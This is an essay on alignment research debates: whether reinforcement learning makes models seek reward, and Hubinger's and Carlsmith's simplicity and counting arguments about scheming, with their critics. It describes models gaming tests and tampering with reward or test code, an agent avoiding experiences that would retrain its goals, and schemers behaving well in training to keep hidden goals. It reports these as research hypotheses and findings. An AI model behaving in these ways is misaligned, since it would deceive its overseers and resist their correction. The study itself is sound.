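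The same episode would reinforce a narrower drive just as strongly. If the agent also had a weight for "add reassuring comments", the episode would raise it by 0.982 too. Turner argues more generally that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so if the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Flawed scoring counts against the drive to pass tests, but it leaves open whether a drive for reward or a collection of patches will replace it.

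Ringer applies similar reasoning to an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The agent earned reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Training had selected for both "go to the coin" and "go right", and the agent had learned the wrong one. This is good evidence that reward can instil an unintended goal about the world. But it does little to rule out reward-seeking in language models, because the CoinRun agent had never read about reward and had no concept of it.

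Some of the disagreement is about whether to reason from the best possible policy or from the path that training takes. Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent carries out. For example, if a drug on the other side of the world had a high value, an algorithm called value iteration would pass that value back through every step needed to reach the drug, until the agent set off to get it. Real agents don't try every action, just as most people never try cocaine.

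Christiano agrees that gradient descent won't find the optimal policy, but doesn't see why it should fail to produce an agent that thinks about reward. If an agent can never start to think about reward because it isn't already doing so, he asks, how did GPT-3 progress from statistical associations between words to thinking about what they mean? Turner replies that predicting text provides exact gradients towards the right answer, while reinforcement learning can update an agent only on what it happened to do. Training will build features that distinguish exits from walls in a maze-solving agent, because the agent needs them to move well, but it doesn't have to represent the number in the computer that triggers the updates.

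A comment on Ringer's post gives a simpler argument for considering the path training takes. A model that aims at something close to reward may score very highly, but gradient descent cannot reach it if every model near it in parameter space scores badly. Steven Byrnes, replying to Finnveden, notes that regularisation techniques such as weight decay can also lead training to produce a policy with slightly lower reward than an alternative.

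Christiano's objection seems strongest for long training on tasks with frequent scoring errors that the agent can notice. A single choice of B was enough to make the toy agent's w₂ start growing quickly. Turner's argument therefore describes early training better than late training, unless the agent can avoid the experiences that would change it.

### An agent that avoids retraining itself

Turner thinks a capable agent might have a way to keep training from changing its goal. For example, an agent that training has taught to seek raspberries, each with a reward of 1, might come to a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. If it understands how training works, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries. It therefore stays out of the maze, and since training can only reinforce what the agent does, it goes on wanting raspberries.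 For the same reason, an agent that cares about putting away rubbish would decline to press its own reward button.

Jacob Cannell objects that an agent able to predict such a large update has in effect already predicted the high reward, and that existing agents that plan ahead would simply get the blueberry. Turner answers that people noticed vices are habit-forming, and avoided them for that reason, long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain.

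Daniel Filan worked out a version with a human evaluator. An agent that training has made honest realises that tricking the evaluator would earn reward, which would make the agent more inclined to trick people, so it avoids the opportunity. Filan wrote this to explain Turner's view, but he doubts it. He thinks training on complicated tasks should also reinforce a habit of trying new things in case they work, and that habit would lead the agent towards manipulation.

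All these stories require an agent that already has firm goals and knows how training will change it. Like a schemer, such an agent chooses its behaviour in training to control what training does to it. The argument gives little reassurance about early training, when a coding agent is still trying whatever might get a program past the tests.

Humans are Turner's main example of reinforcement learners that care about more than reward, but the evidence from them is mixed. Turner suspects that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, which suggests that something close to reward matters to them. Christiano thinks the comparison with humans shows little either way, because evolution built much more into the brain than a procedure for finding whatever gets high reward.

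### Which concept the model has first

A language model has learned most of its concepts before reinforcement learning begins. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton argues from this that training will point a model at its task before any rival goal can form. The essay is about scheming and sets aside models that optimise reward directly, but its reasoning about which goals form first is relevant to them too.

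A schemer needs to pursue goals, care about what happens after the episode, understand what its developers want and know that it is in training. Wheaton argues that a model understands what its developers want before it meets the other conditions. Pretraining gives it good concepts of following instructions and of ethical limits, and developers can describe the task to it in words from the start of fine-tuning. To produce an aligned model, training then only has to direct it towards concepts it already has. If the model's idea of the task is slightly wrong, it can't fake good behaviour, because it can't tell its own goal from the intended one. It will make mistakes, and each mistake lets gradient descent correct the idea.

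A model has something to hide only if it develops some other goal before it understands the task. Wheaton thinks long-term goals would form too slowly for this to happen. A slightly longer time horizon improves a model's score only if the model knows it is in training, and that knowledge improves its score only if its horizon is already long. Gradient descent adjusts each weight by its separate effect on the score, so it wouldn't push the model toward either.

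The weakest part of this argument is the idea that training must supply the knowledge. As one reply to Wheaton pointed out, even GPT-3 probably knew about gradient descent from pretraining.

The same point weakens the argument from order more when it is applied to reward-seeking. Pretraining teaches the model the concepts of both reward and following instructions, so training could make either one its goal. Wheaton's mechanism also corrects the model towards whatever the grader actually scores, so a faulty test would push a faithful agent towards satisfying the grader. The argument from order therefore gives more reason to doubt that a model will scheme than to doubt that it will seek reward.

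Still, a model can have a concept without using it. In the toy example, w₂ grew only while the agent was predicting reward. A language model might have detailed knowledge of reinforcement learning and never use it while fixing a spreadsheet. But a model that reasons in writing before it acts can use the concept by writing one sentence about what the grader probably checks. If the attempt succeeds, training reinforces that sentence along with the rest of the attempt.

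### Revisions and new evidence since 2022

In 2025 Turner withdrew part of the argument. The original essay had assumed that an agent would learn to value things like tidying up well before it had any concept of reward, as children come to value their friends long before they hear of dopamine. Turner now says this doesn't hold for language models, which already know the concept when reinforcement learning begins, and considers reward optimisation more likely than Turner did in 2022. Turner also fears that models have absorbed a stereotype of clever AI as always chasing reward, and may act it out. Turner now thinks it would also be easy to deliberately make a language model put reward first, if only by telling it to.

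Turner still holds the main claim, and predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a reward optimiser. A model would count against this prediction only if it chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and tampered with the reward signal to get it, without its developers having trained or told it to maximise reward. Turner calls the hard-coding of test answers specification gaming, meaning an unintended solution to the task, and doesn't take it as evidence that a model values the reward signal. Turner also cites an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude gradually towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

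Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, provide some evidence for the underlying mechanism. They had a model solve programming tasks under a prompt that encouraged cheating, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without that prompt. The trained model cheated more than before. Every answer it had learned from was honest, so the cause must have been something else in the text. One plausible cause is the model's reasoning about the tests. It mentioned a test case in 50% of the reasoning traces and stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%. This fits Turner's view that training strengthens whatever thinking accompanies a success, and not only the kind of outcome that earned the reward. It also suggests that accurate scoring alone may not keep a model's goals on the task, since training may reinforce thoughts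 about the grader even when the model behaves well.

Critics of the distinction between specification gaming and reward optimisation reply that it may make little practical difference. A deployed agent usually has no reward number to overwrite. Some researchers think that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, wouldn't have tampered with its reward circuitry even if it could, but had a goal to "solve the task" in a sense that included interfering with the testing code. That goal is about the world, but it is closer to passing the grader than to doing what the user wanted.

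Turner's argument covers only policy-gradient methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of other reinforcement learning algorithms. Some of these plan ahead by searching for actions that lead to high predicted reward, so a form of reward-seeking is part of their design. But the search often relies on a learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the actual reward. These methods matter less for a coding agent trained with PPO, but developers could adopt them later.

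By July 2026 the debate had led researchers to try testing models directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the CoinRun agent that Ringer discussed, as an example of a model that produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

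## The case that long-term goals about the world are simplest, and how small the difference may be

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that a sufficiently capable model would probably have a long-term goal about the world and do well in training to further it. That goal might have little to do with what the model's developers wanted. Turner and Redwood Research disagree about whether training instils drives about the task or a goal about reward, and Hubinger expects neither. One reason is that a long-term goal about the world can be simpler than any of the alternatives.

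Hubinger assumes that training is hard and varied enough that a model can score perfectly only if it fully understands what its developers want. The CoinRun agent that always ran to the right didn't need to understand this, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. If developers kept finding such gaps and adding training cases that exposed them, only models that knew they were supposed to get the coin would still score perfectly. Those models would behave the same way in training but could do so for different reasons.

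### Three reasons to obey

Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, in which the Christian God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to learn the Bible's instructions and obey them. Blaise Pascal would rather study mathematics, but he thinks he may go to hell if he disobeys, so he reads the Bible as carefully as Luther and follows it just as well.

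A coding agent could resemble any of the three.

| The agent resembles | What it stores as its goal | What it works out as it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Christ | A full description of the code its developers want | How to write that code |
| Luther | A pointer to whatever its developers want | What they want, and how to write it |
| Pascal | Any long-term goal, such as paperclips | That obeying helps, what the developers want, and how to write it |

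The Pascal agent has the most to work out, but this doesn't make it a more complex network in Hubinger's sense. Its conclusions exist only in the activations, the temporary values that a network computes for each input, so they take up no space in the weights. Hubinger treats the complexity of each agent as a sum:

complexity of agent = complexity of world model + complexity of optimiser + complexity of goal

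The optimiser is the procedure that searches for actions that achieve the goal. All three agents have to understand the world and plan equally well, so the first two terms are the same and only the goal differs. The Christ agent needs enough storage for everything its developers want. The Luther agent needs enough for the shortest pointer that correctly picks out their wishes in every situation. The Pascal agent needs only enough for the shortest long-term goal, since any long-term goal would give it a reason to behave well.

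If the developers want something more complicated, the first two agents become more complex, but the third, the schemer, does not. Hubinger concludes that the schemer must be the simplest of the three once the developers' wishes are complicated enough. By the same reasoning, a simple training objective makes scheming less likely, so Hubinger guessed that models trained only to predict text would not scheme, but thought this might change once developers also trained them to please people.

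### When the order of learning matters

This comparison assumes low path dependence, meaning that training finds the simplest solution whatever it learned first. For high path dependence, Hubinger compares the routes by which training could reach each kind of agent. A route is more likely if it is short and if each step raises the score a lot. All three routes start from an agent with proxies such as "go right", which are rough substitutes for the intended goal.

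Training would produce a Christ agent only if it perfected the proxies before the agent learned that it was in training. Hubinger considers this unlikely because each refinement of a proxy helps less than the one before, and early in training an agent usually gains more from learning how the world works. So the agent will probably know more about what its developers want than its proxies reflect. Training can then raise the score by replacing the proxies with a pointer to that knowledge, which produces a Luther agent. But the first pointer is likely to be slightly wrong, like the duckling's rule for finding its mother, and training has to correct it one case at a time.

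The route to a Pascal agent is shorter because training only has to extend a proxy in time, from getting coins in this episode to getting coins for ever. An agent that wants coins for ever and understands training has a reason to do whatever training rewards, so its score immediately becomes as good as its knowledge allows. After that, its goal makes no difference to its score, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change.

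In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk doubted that extending a proxy is such a small change. The agent would need to be able to plan over long periods, and some useful proxies, such as "start wrapping up", make sense only near the end of a task. Wheaton's objection about time horizons applies here too, so Hubinger's route works only if the agent already knows it is in training, as a capable coding agent probably would.

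Simplicity should determine a schemer's goal only when training has low path dependence. The agent should then end up with the simplest long-term goal available. With high path dependence, it should instead end up with an extended version of some early drive, which need not be simple.

In the comments on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger put the chance of schemers at about 80% if reinforcement learning in complex environments was the first route to transformative AI, but asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Paul Christiano replied that Hubinger's related estimate, a 60% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by schemers, was quite implausible.

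### How large the saving could be

Hubinger ranks the three agents but does not measure how far apart they are. Hubinger describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning that training favours schemers by that many bits and developers have to make up the difference. If the gap is 10 bits, a fairly easy technique such as combining several models might close it. If it is 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training completely. Hubinger did not know which was closer to the truth, but would have been surprised by a gap of only one or two bits.

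In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith tries to estimate how much of the gap comes from the goal. He compares the simplest goals of four kinds: the one developers intend, an unintended one that happens to score equally well, reward on the episode, and one that motivates scheming. The intended goal could be something like collecting gold coins during the episode, rather than about as complicated as human values, as writers on scheming often assume. A schemer's goal would then save much less complexity.

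Even if the intended goal is complicated, the size of the concept limits the saving. Carlsmith estimates that a concept such as honesty takes at most about a million of a model's trillion parameters. A schemer can't save even those, because it has to know what honesty is to appear honest, so the only possible saving is in the pointer.

Carlsmith illustrates how pointers might differ in length by imagining that the model keeps its concepts in a numbered database, ordered from fewest parameters to most. Pleasure might take 23 parameters and come 15th, while wabi-sabi might take 10,000 and come 125,355th. A pointer is then an instruction to pursue the concept at a given address. In binary, 15 has 4 digits and 125,355 has 17, so pointing at wabi-sabi takes 13 more bits than pointing at pleasure.

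Carlsmith doubts that real networks work like this. The picture also needs a reason why concepts that are easy to store should be easy to point at. But the argument for scheming requires only that some concepts be easier to point at than others, whatever the reason. Carlsmith uses a second set of invented addresses to show how a schemer could then have an advantage.

| Goal | Address in the database | Binary digits in the address |
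|---|---|---|
| A goal that motivates scheming | Somewhere from 1 to 100 | 7 or fewer |
| The intended goal | 12,634 | 14 |
| Reward on the episode | 35,364 | 16 |

The intended goal and reward each have one address, so training can produce either goal only by using its address. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training can use whichever suitable concept comes first. In this example, the schemer's pointer is at least 7 bits shorter than the intended goal's and at least 9 bits shorter than reward's. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to argue that schemers are simpler.

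Carlsmith then considers a far bigger database, with 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a million billion. Fifty binary digits, or bits, would be enough to give each concept its own address, so an efficient system would use no more than 50 bits per address on average. If each bit takes one parameter, and the simplest goal that doesn't lead to scheming has an address of roughly average length, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters. In a model with a trillion parameters, this is one part in 20 billion.

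Carlsmith offers this calculation as an intuition and expects the details to be tricky. Assuming an address of average length seems to overstate how much the schemer saves, because efficient codes give shorter addresses to whatever a system uses most, and a model in training deals with instructions and grading all the time. If every address had the same length, the schemer would save nothing.

Fifty bits is much closer to Hubinger's easy case than to the hard one. But Carlsmith's bits measure storage, while Hubinger's measure how strongly training favours schemers. The two match only if training halves a goal's probability for each extra bit needed to store it.

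### Whether the intended goal has an address

Carlsmith's estimate also assumes that the model already stores the intended goal as a concept. Kirk used a similar assumption against Hubinger's sum. To do well in training, a schemer needs to represent what training rewards. If the schemer's world model contains that representation, an aligned agent with the same world model can point to it, so the aligned agent's goal should be about as short as the schemer's.

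Hubinger answers that a schemer needs only the facts from which it can work out, each time it runs, what its developers want. Its weights therefore need not contain a finished description for an aligned agent to point to. A reader who had raised the same objection later reported agreeing with Hubinger after a conversation. In the case they discussed, training favours simplicity so strongly that it shrinks the world model too, perhaps to little more than the laws of physics, and the network derives everything else as it runs. In such a network, a goal about hydrogen would be short, but a goal about what the developers want would have to be spelled out in full, so the difference in length could be far more than 50 bits.

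Today's language models, by contrast, store an enormous number of human concepts in their weights, probably because looking something up takes far less computation than deriving it from physics. If the coding agent already has a concept of following its user's instructions, Carlsmith's small estimate seems more relevant to it than Hubinger's large one. Hubinger's case might become more relevant if future training selected much more strongly for simplicity and let models compute for much longer.

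### The hydrogen test

Carlsmith tests the simplicity argument by asking what goal it implies a schemer would have. If training selects very strongly for simple goals, and the order of learning doesn't matter, the model should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith uses "maximise hydrogen" as a stand-in for this goal. A model trained to collect gold coins should therefore end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen never mattered during its training.

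Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. Most stories about schemers give them a goal with some connection to their training, such as having as much gold as possible for all time. Those stories fit high path dependence, where the schemer's goal is an extension of an early drive. But a writer who relies on them can't also assume that training found the simplest goal.

One way to rescue the simplicity argument is to suppose that a concept becomes simpler for a model to pursue if it was important in training. For humans, "threat" seems a simpler idea than "hydrogen", presumably because threats mattered more to our ancestors. This would explain why a model trained on gold would pursue gold. But the intended goal and reward are among the most important things in training, so they would become simpler to pursue too. A schemer's goal might still be the simplest, but by a smaller margin.

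Strong selection for simplicity also conflicts with the idea that scheming protects a model's goal. A schemer behaves well in training partly so that training will not change its goal. If training keeps simplifying goals however well the model behaves, a model whose goal is slightly too complicated will lose it, and so has less reason to scheme. Hubinger suggested in discussion that the model might still behave well in case its goal turned out to be the one that training favours. Carlsmith replied that a model able to see that its goal could be simpler would know that training did not favour that goal.

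It's also unclear why a preference for simplicity should extend to goals. A common explanation for why neural networks work so well is that they favour simple patterns and real-world patterns tend to be simple. On this explanation, simple beliefs are more likely to be accurate. But goals aren't true or false, so simplicity can't make them more accurate. Carlsmith compares a network with simple goals to a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still prefers a simple morality because simple theories have worked well elsewhere.

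Carlsmith's preferred explanation, that spare parameters can be used for other things that earn reward, applies to goals. But if a shorter pointer frees only 50 parameters out of a trillion, the extra reward must be tiny.

Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small. He gives more weight to the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

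### Counting goals

Hubinger's talk also makes a counting argument, which is distinct from the simplicity argument. There is essentially only one way to be Christ, because it requires wanting exactly what God wants. There are several ways to be Luther, who could work from any of several equivalent copies of the Bible, and an enormous number of ways to be Pascal, who can care about anything.

The simplicity argument compares the simplest goal of each kind, so it could succeed even if only one goal motivated scheming, as long as that goal was the simplest. The counting argument compares the number of goals of each kind, so if enough goals motivated scheming, it could succeed even if each of them was slightly more complicated than reward.

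Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, training will probably produce a schemer because more of the high-scoring models are schemers than non-schemers. In the hazy version, there merely seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. Carlsmith relies more on the hazy version, though he admits it isn't especially principled.

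Belrose and Pope (2024) parody the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Many more functions memorise a set of training examples than follow the rule behind them, because a function that memorises can give any output on new examples. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that memorise.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get all 992 training problems right is

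19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

This number has more than 430 million digits. The proportion of these functions that also get at least half of the other problems right is so small that high-precision software rounds it to zero. Yet the real network learned to add numbers it had never seen.

Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that rule out a possible defense of counting, that networks can't represent most of the bad functions. They deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance on new examples, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training passes through a region full of such bad solutions and still finds a good one.

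Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favours one over another. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draws a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random on the edge, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

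The count of schemers likewise means little without an account of how training selects goals. A reader of the 2026 essay replied that, on almost any way of listing the possible goals, only a tiny fraction would be good for humans. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", and noted that most possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce something without legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, which becomes weaker the less the count resembles real training.

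### Hubinger's and Carlsmith's replies

In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, or settings of a network's parameters, rather than the functions they compute. Hubinger's example is fitting a set of points that lie on a straight line. The line is a single function, but a huge number of programs compute it, because anyone can take the shortest program and add comments or other code that does nothing.

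If a program's memory has 50 bits and a function needs only 10 of them, the other 40 can take any values, so 2⁴⁰ settings of the memory compute that function. A function that needs 20 bits has only 2³⁰ settings, about a thousandth as many. Counting settings therefore favours short programs. It also predicts that networks will learn the rule for addition, because the rule is much shorter than a list of memorised answers.

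With this way of counting, the counting argument and the simplicity argument become largely the same. A comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* calls them "two sides of the same coin", since a shorter specification leaves more bits that can take any value. The parody no longer applies to the counting argument, but the argument now depends on the length of each goal's description, and Carlsmith's estimate suggests that these lengths may differ very little.

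Turner objected that Hubinger's claim that there is only one Christ makes no sense as a count of a network's parameter settings, because a vast number of settings produce identical behaviour. Hubinger answered that the talk had been a simplified version, and would be happy to count the settings of a real network but doesn't think anyone understands real networks well enough to do it. Belrose added that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed structure and does not search through programs of different lengths. Until somebody can count a real network's settings, the argument can't provide a probability that a given model will scheme.

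Carlsmith defended the hazy version with another analogy. Bob lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that Bob ate out on Saturday, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob recently went golfing, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. That shouldn't change our minds much about what he ate. Carlsmith argued that we likewise learn little about whether networks scheme from the fact that they don't memorise.

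The analogy probably understates the problem, because gradient descent produces both a network's rule for addition and whatever goals it has, while Bob's taste in sport may have nothing to do with his taste in food. Carlsmith accepts that if networks fail to memorise because of a bias in training that also disfavours schemers, this would count against scheming. The obvious candidate is a bias towards simplicity, but that might favour schemers instead.

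The CoinRun experiments provide some evidence on this point. When experimenters moved the coin away from its usual place in only a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go to the coin. It learned none of the huge number of strange goals that would also have fitted those levels. The reply in the comment about two sides of a coin is that an agent that can scheme will do well in training whatever its goal is, so adding more levels can't rule out strange goals. The CoinRun agent was far from able to scheme, so its result is little evidence about a model that can.

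Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a separate part for its goal, an idea Hubinger's sum depends on. A network that kept its planning fully separate would have to store a lot of information useless for its present goal, in case it ever got a different one. Training usually does better by shaping the whole network for the tasks it faces. If a model's goal is only a convenient description of many learned habits, training has no separate goal to replace with a shorter one. Carlsmith replies that people have explicit goals, such as getting to New York, and buy plane tickets because of them. A model that plans as people do could have such goals too, even if most of its behaviour is habit.

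Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody is a good reason to reject the strict counting argument, but such a low estimate needs positive evidence that training is unlikely to produce schemers. They mention some evidence of this kind, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a real opportunity. Carlsmith did not discuss this evidence in his reply, but he accepted that good evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh a counting argument.

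### What a shorter chain of reasoning would leave

A schemer could also become simpler by losing a step in its reasoning. If the coding agent reasons "I want paperclips, so I should get high reward, so I should do what the grader rewards", removing the first step leaves an agent that wants reward. This resembles Redwood Research's argument that a schemer's unused reservations might atrophy.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, accepts that this could happen but says the chain might have a different middle step. The agent might reason "I want paperclips, so I should behave as my developers want". Removing the first step would leave an agent that wants to behave well. Where the scoring is flawed, "behave well" needs exceptions that "get high reward" does not, so Ngo's alternative works best when the scoring is accurate. Ngo thinks it may be more realistic to expect both drives to form, in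 which case the outcome would depend on how the agent resolves conflicts between them.

One reply to Ngo is that removing the first step might not save anything. An agent that wants paperclips and can plan doesn't need to store the middle step, "I should get high reward", because it can work this out. Replacing paperclips with reward would then mean storing a new goal, which might be longer than the old one. The change would make the schemer shorter only if it had already stored the middle step as a habit.

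Hubinger agrees that the extra steps make schemers slower, but doubts that this will prevent scheming. Developers build bigger models to allow more computation. Hubinger also cites experiments on translation models of different sizes, where the smallest models that could fit the training data perfectly did worst on new sentences. Hubinger infers that a training method that strongly favoured minimal computation would produce models that generalise poorly, and that developers would therefore avoid it.

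### Reward as one address among many

In Carlsmith's database, a goal about reward is no simpler for being about the model itself. Reward has an address like any other concept, and the invented example puts it further down the list than the intended goal. Hubinger suspects that reward would be complicated to point to in practice. Asked at the talk whether the reward signal might be easy to point to, Hubinger answered that it could mean the output of the reward function or the state of certain transistors. Both are usually complicated to describe in terms of the agent's surroundings, so Hubinger expects the simplest pointer to be about something more familiar, such as people.

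Hubinger also suggested that training could expose an agent that cared about the signal itself by changing the number in the computer while keeping the developers' instructions the same. This would catch an agent that aimed at the wrong copy of its reward. But the training software still has to score the agent on that test, and an agent that aimed at that score would pass.

Another participant in the 2024 debate pointed out that a model's picture of the world probably also includes many close substitutes for reward, which track it almost perfectly, and Hubinger agreed. For the coding agent, these might include the test results, the log file and the grader's approval. If acceptable targets were scattered at random over a list of 2⁵⁰ concepts, a single target would on average be about halfway down, and its address would take about 49 bits. With 1,000 acceptable targets, the first would on average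 be near address 2⁴⁰ and take about 40 bits. Each doubling of the number of targets shortens the address by roughly one bit. A schemer could use almost any concept on the list, so its address would take hardly any bits.

The same debate produced a reason to expect long-term targets to outnumber those close to reward. A network that plans well probably makes many predictions about distant outcomes, but it needs to compute only one quantity that tracks reward. If training picked one of these quantities at random to be the goal, it would probably pick a distant outcome. But if Turner is right that training strengthens whatever thinking accompanies a success, training instead favours concepts that the agent uses constantly as it works. For a coding agent, those are more likely to be tests, instructions and grading than hydrogen.

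## Whether gradient descent favours simple goals, and how strongly

Carlsmith estimates that a schemer's goal saves at most 50 bits, but how much that matters depends on how strongly training favours shorter goals. A strong bias towards short goals would make Hubinger's schemers and Redwood Research's reward-seekers more plausible, and Turner's collections of drives less so. Researchers have looked for such a bias mostly in small networks that sort inputs into two classes.

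### A limit on how often complex functions appear

Suppose somebody sets all the weights of a network at random. The network then computes some function, meaning that it gives some answer to every possible input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a general theorem to this case. The chance P(f) that random weights produce a function f satisfies

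P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the length in bits of the shortest description of f, while a and b are constants that depend on the kind of network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit halves the maximum chance. But this is only a maximum, so a simple function can still be rare. The theorem doesn't prove that networks are biased, because a network that produced every function equally often would satisfy it too.

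Carlsmith worries that a closely related result, the Levin bound, is nearly trivial. Anyone who knows how often random weights produce each function can give the functions code names, with the shortest names for the most common. A function that comes up one time in eight gets a 3-bit name, and one that comes up one time in 1,024 gets a 10-bit name. Common functions therefore have short descriptions, whatever they are. The bound would hold for any way of choosing weights, so we could learn nothing from it about neural networks in particular.

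The bound is somewhat informative if a short program can describe the network and how its weights are chosen. Adding that same program to any code name gives a working description in an ordinary language such as Python, so common functions must have fairly short descriptions in Python too. But the program would be much longer than 50 bits, which is about six characters of text, so the bound can't show which of two goals is more likely when their descriptions differ in length by so little.

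### Random networks and trained networks

Carlsmith finds the experiments more substantive, because they measure complexity without reference to probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and a single yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 answers completely describes what the network does. There are 2¹²⁸ possible strings, about 3 × 10³⁸. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each string appeared. They measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which gives repetitive strings a low score, much as a file compressor makes repetitive files smaller.

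All the frequent strings had low complexity. The researchers estimated that the most likely function was about 10³⁹ times as likely as the least likely. Most of that range is an extrapolation, since they could measure only about ten orders of magnitude with ten billion draws. The pattern was similar under other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and in a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

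Developers don't pick weights at random, so the next step was to compare random weights with trained ones. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, repeating the training up to a million times from different starting weights. They stopped each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly, then recorded its answers on 100 new images. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the runs.

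The researchers then estimated which answers the network would give with random weights that fit the training images. The same few tens of answer sets dominated, and the two methods usually agreed on the probability of each to within a factor of ten. They found similar agreement for pictures of clothes and for film reviews. Most of the bias therefore seems to come from the network's design, with gradient descent making smaller differences that depend on settings such as the batch size.

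Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions by changing the spread of the starting weights. A narrow spread produced a strong bias, and the network did well on new inputs when the true rule was simple. The network did much worse with a wide spread, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

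A bias this large can still be too weak to favour simple functions overall, because there are so many complex ones. About 2ᴷ functions have complexity K, so each extra bit doubles their number. If each extra bit also halves the chance of any particular function, the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this balance in the networks that did well. With a weaker bias, random weights would mostly produce complex functions.

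### From bits to odds

The constant a in the bound works as an exchange rate between bits and probability. If actual probabilities stay close to the maximum, a goal that is Δ bits shorter than another is favoured by odds of

2^(aΔ) to 1

At a = 1, Carlsmith's 50 bits give odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. The table shows how quickly the odds shrink when the bias is less steep. Its last column uses the 1,580-bit difference between a kludge and a reward-seeker in the invented example with 40 environments.

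| Value of a | Odds from 50 bits | Odds from 1,580 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10¹⁵ to 1 | About 10⁴⁷⁶ to 1 |
| 0.1 | 32 to 1 | About 10⁴⁸ to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 to 1 | 57,000 to 1 |

The saving is tiny as a share of the model, as Carlsmith argues, but it could still decide the outcome if a is near 1. If a is 0.01, almost anything else about training would matter more. The comparison between a reward-seeker and a kludge depends less on a, as long as the kludge really is more than a thousand bits longer.

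A low value of a would weaken the simplicity argument for schemers but strengthen the counting argument. Suppose a is 0.5 and the number of suitable goals doubles with each extra bit, as the number of functions does. A given goal that is 50 bits longer than another is then 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times less likely. But there are 2⁵⁰ times as many goals of the longer length, so together they are about 34 million times as likely as the shorter ones together. Training would probably produce some complicated goal, and Hubinger's simplest possible schemer would be an unlikely result. A low a would also make kludges more likely, since they are long but enormously numerous.

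Nobody has measured *a* for goals, and present tools are far too coarse to do so by examining a large network's weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters. Their estimate was one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), or about 1.2 billion bits. The simplest version of their method usually gives answers that are too small by millions of orders of magnitude, whereas a difference of 50 bits is only 15 orders of magnitude. Their improved version does better, but they don't know how close it comes to the truth.

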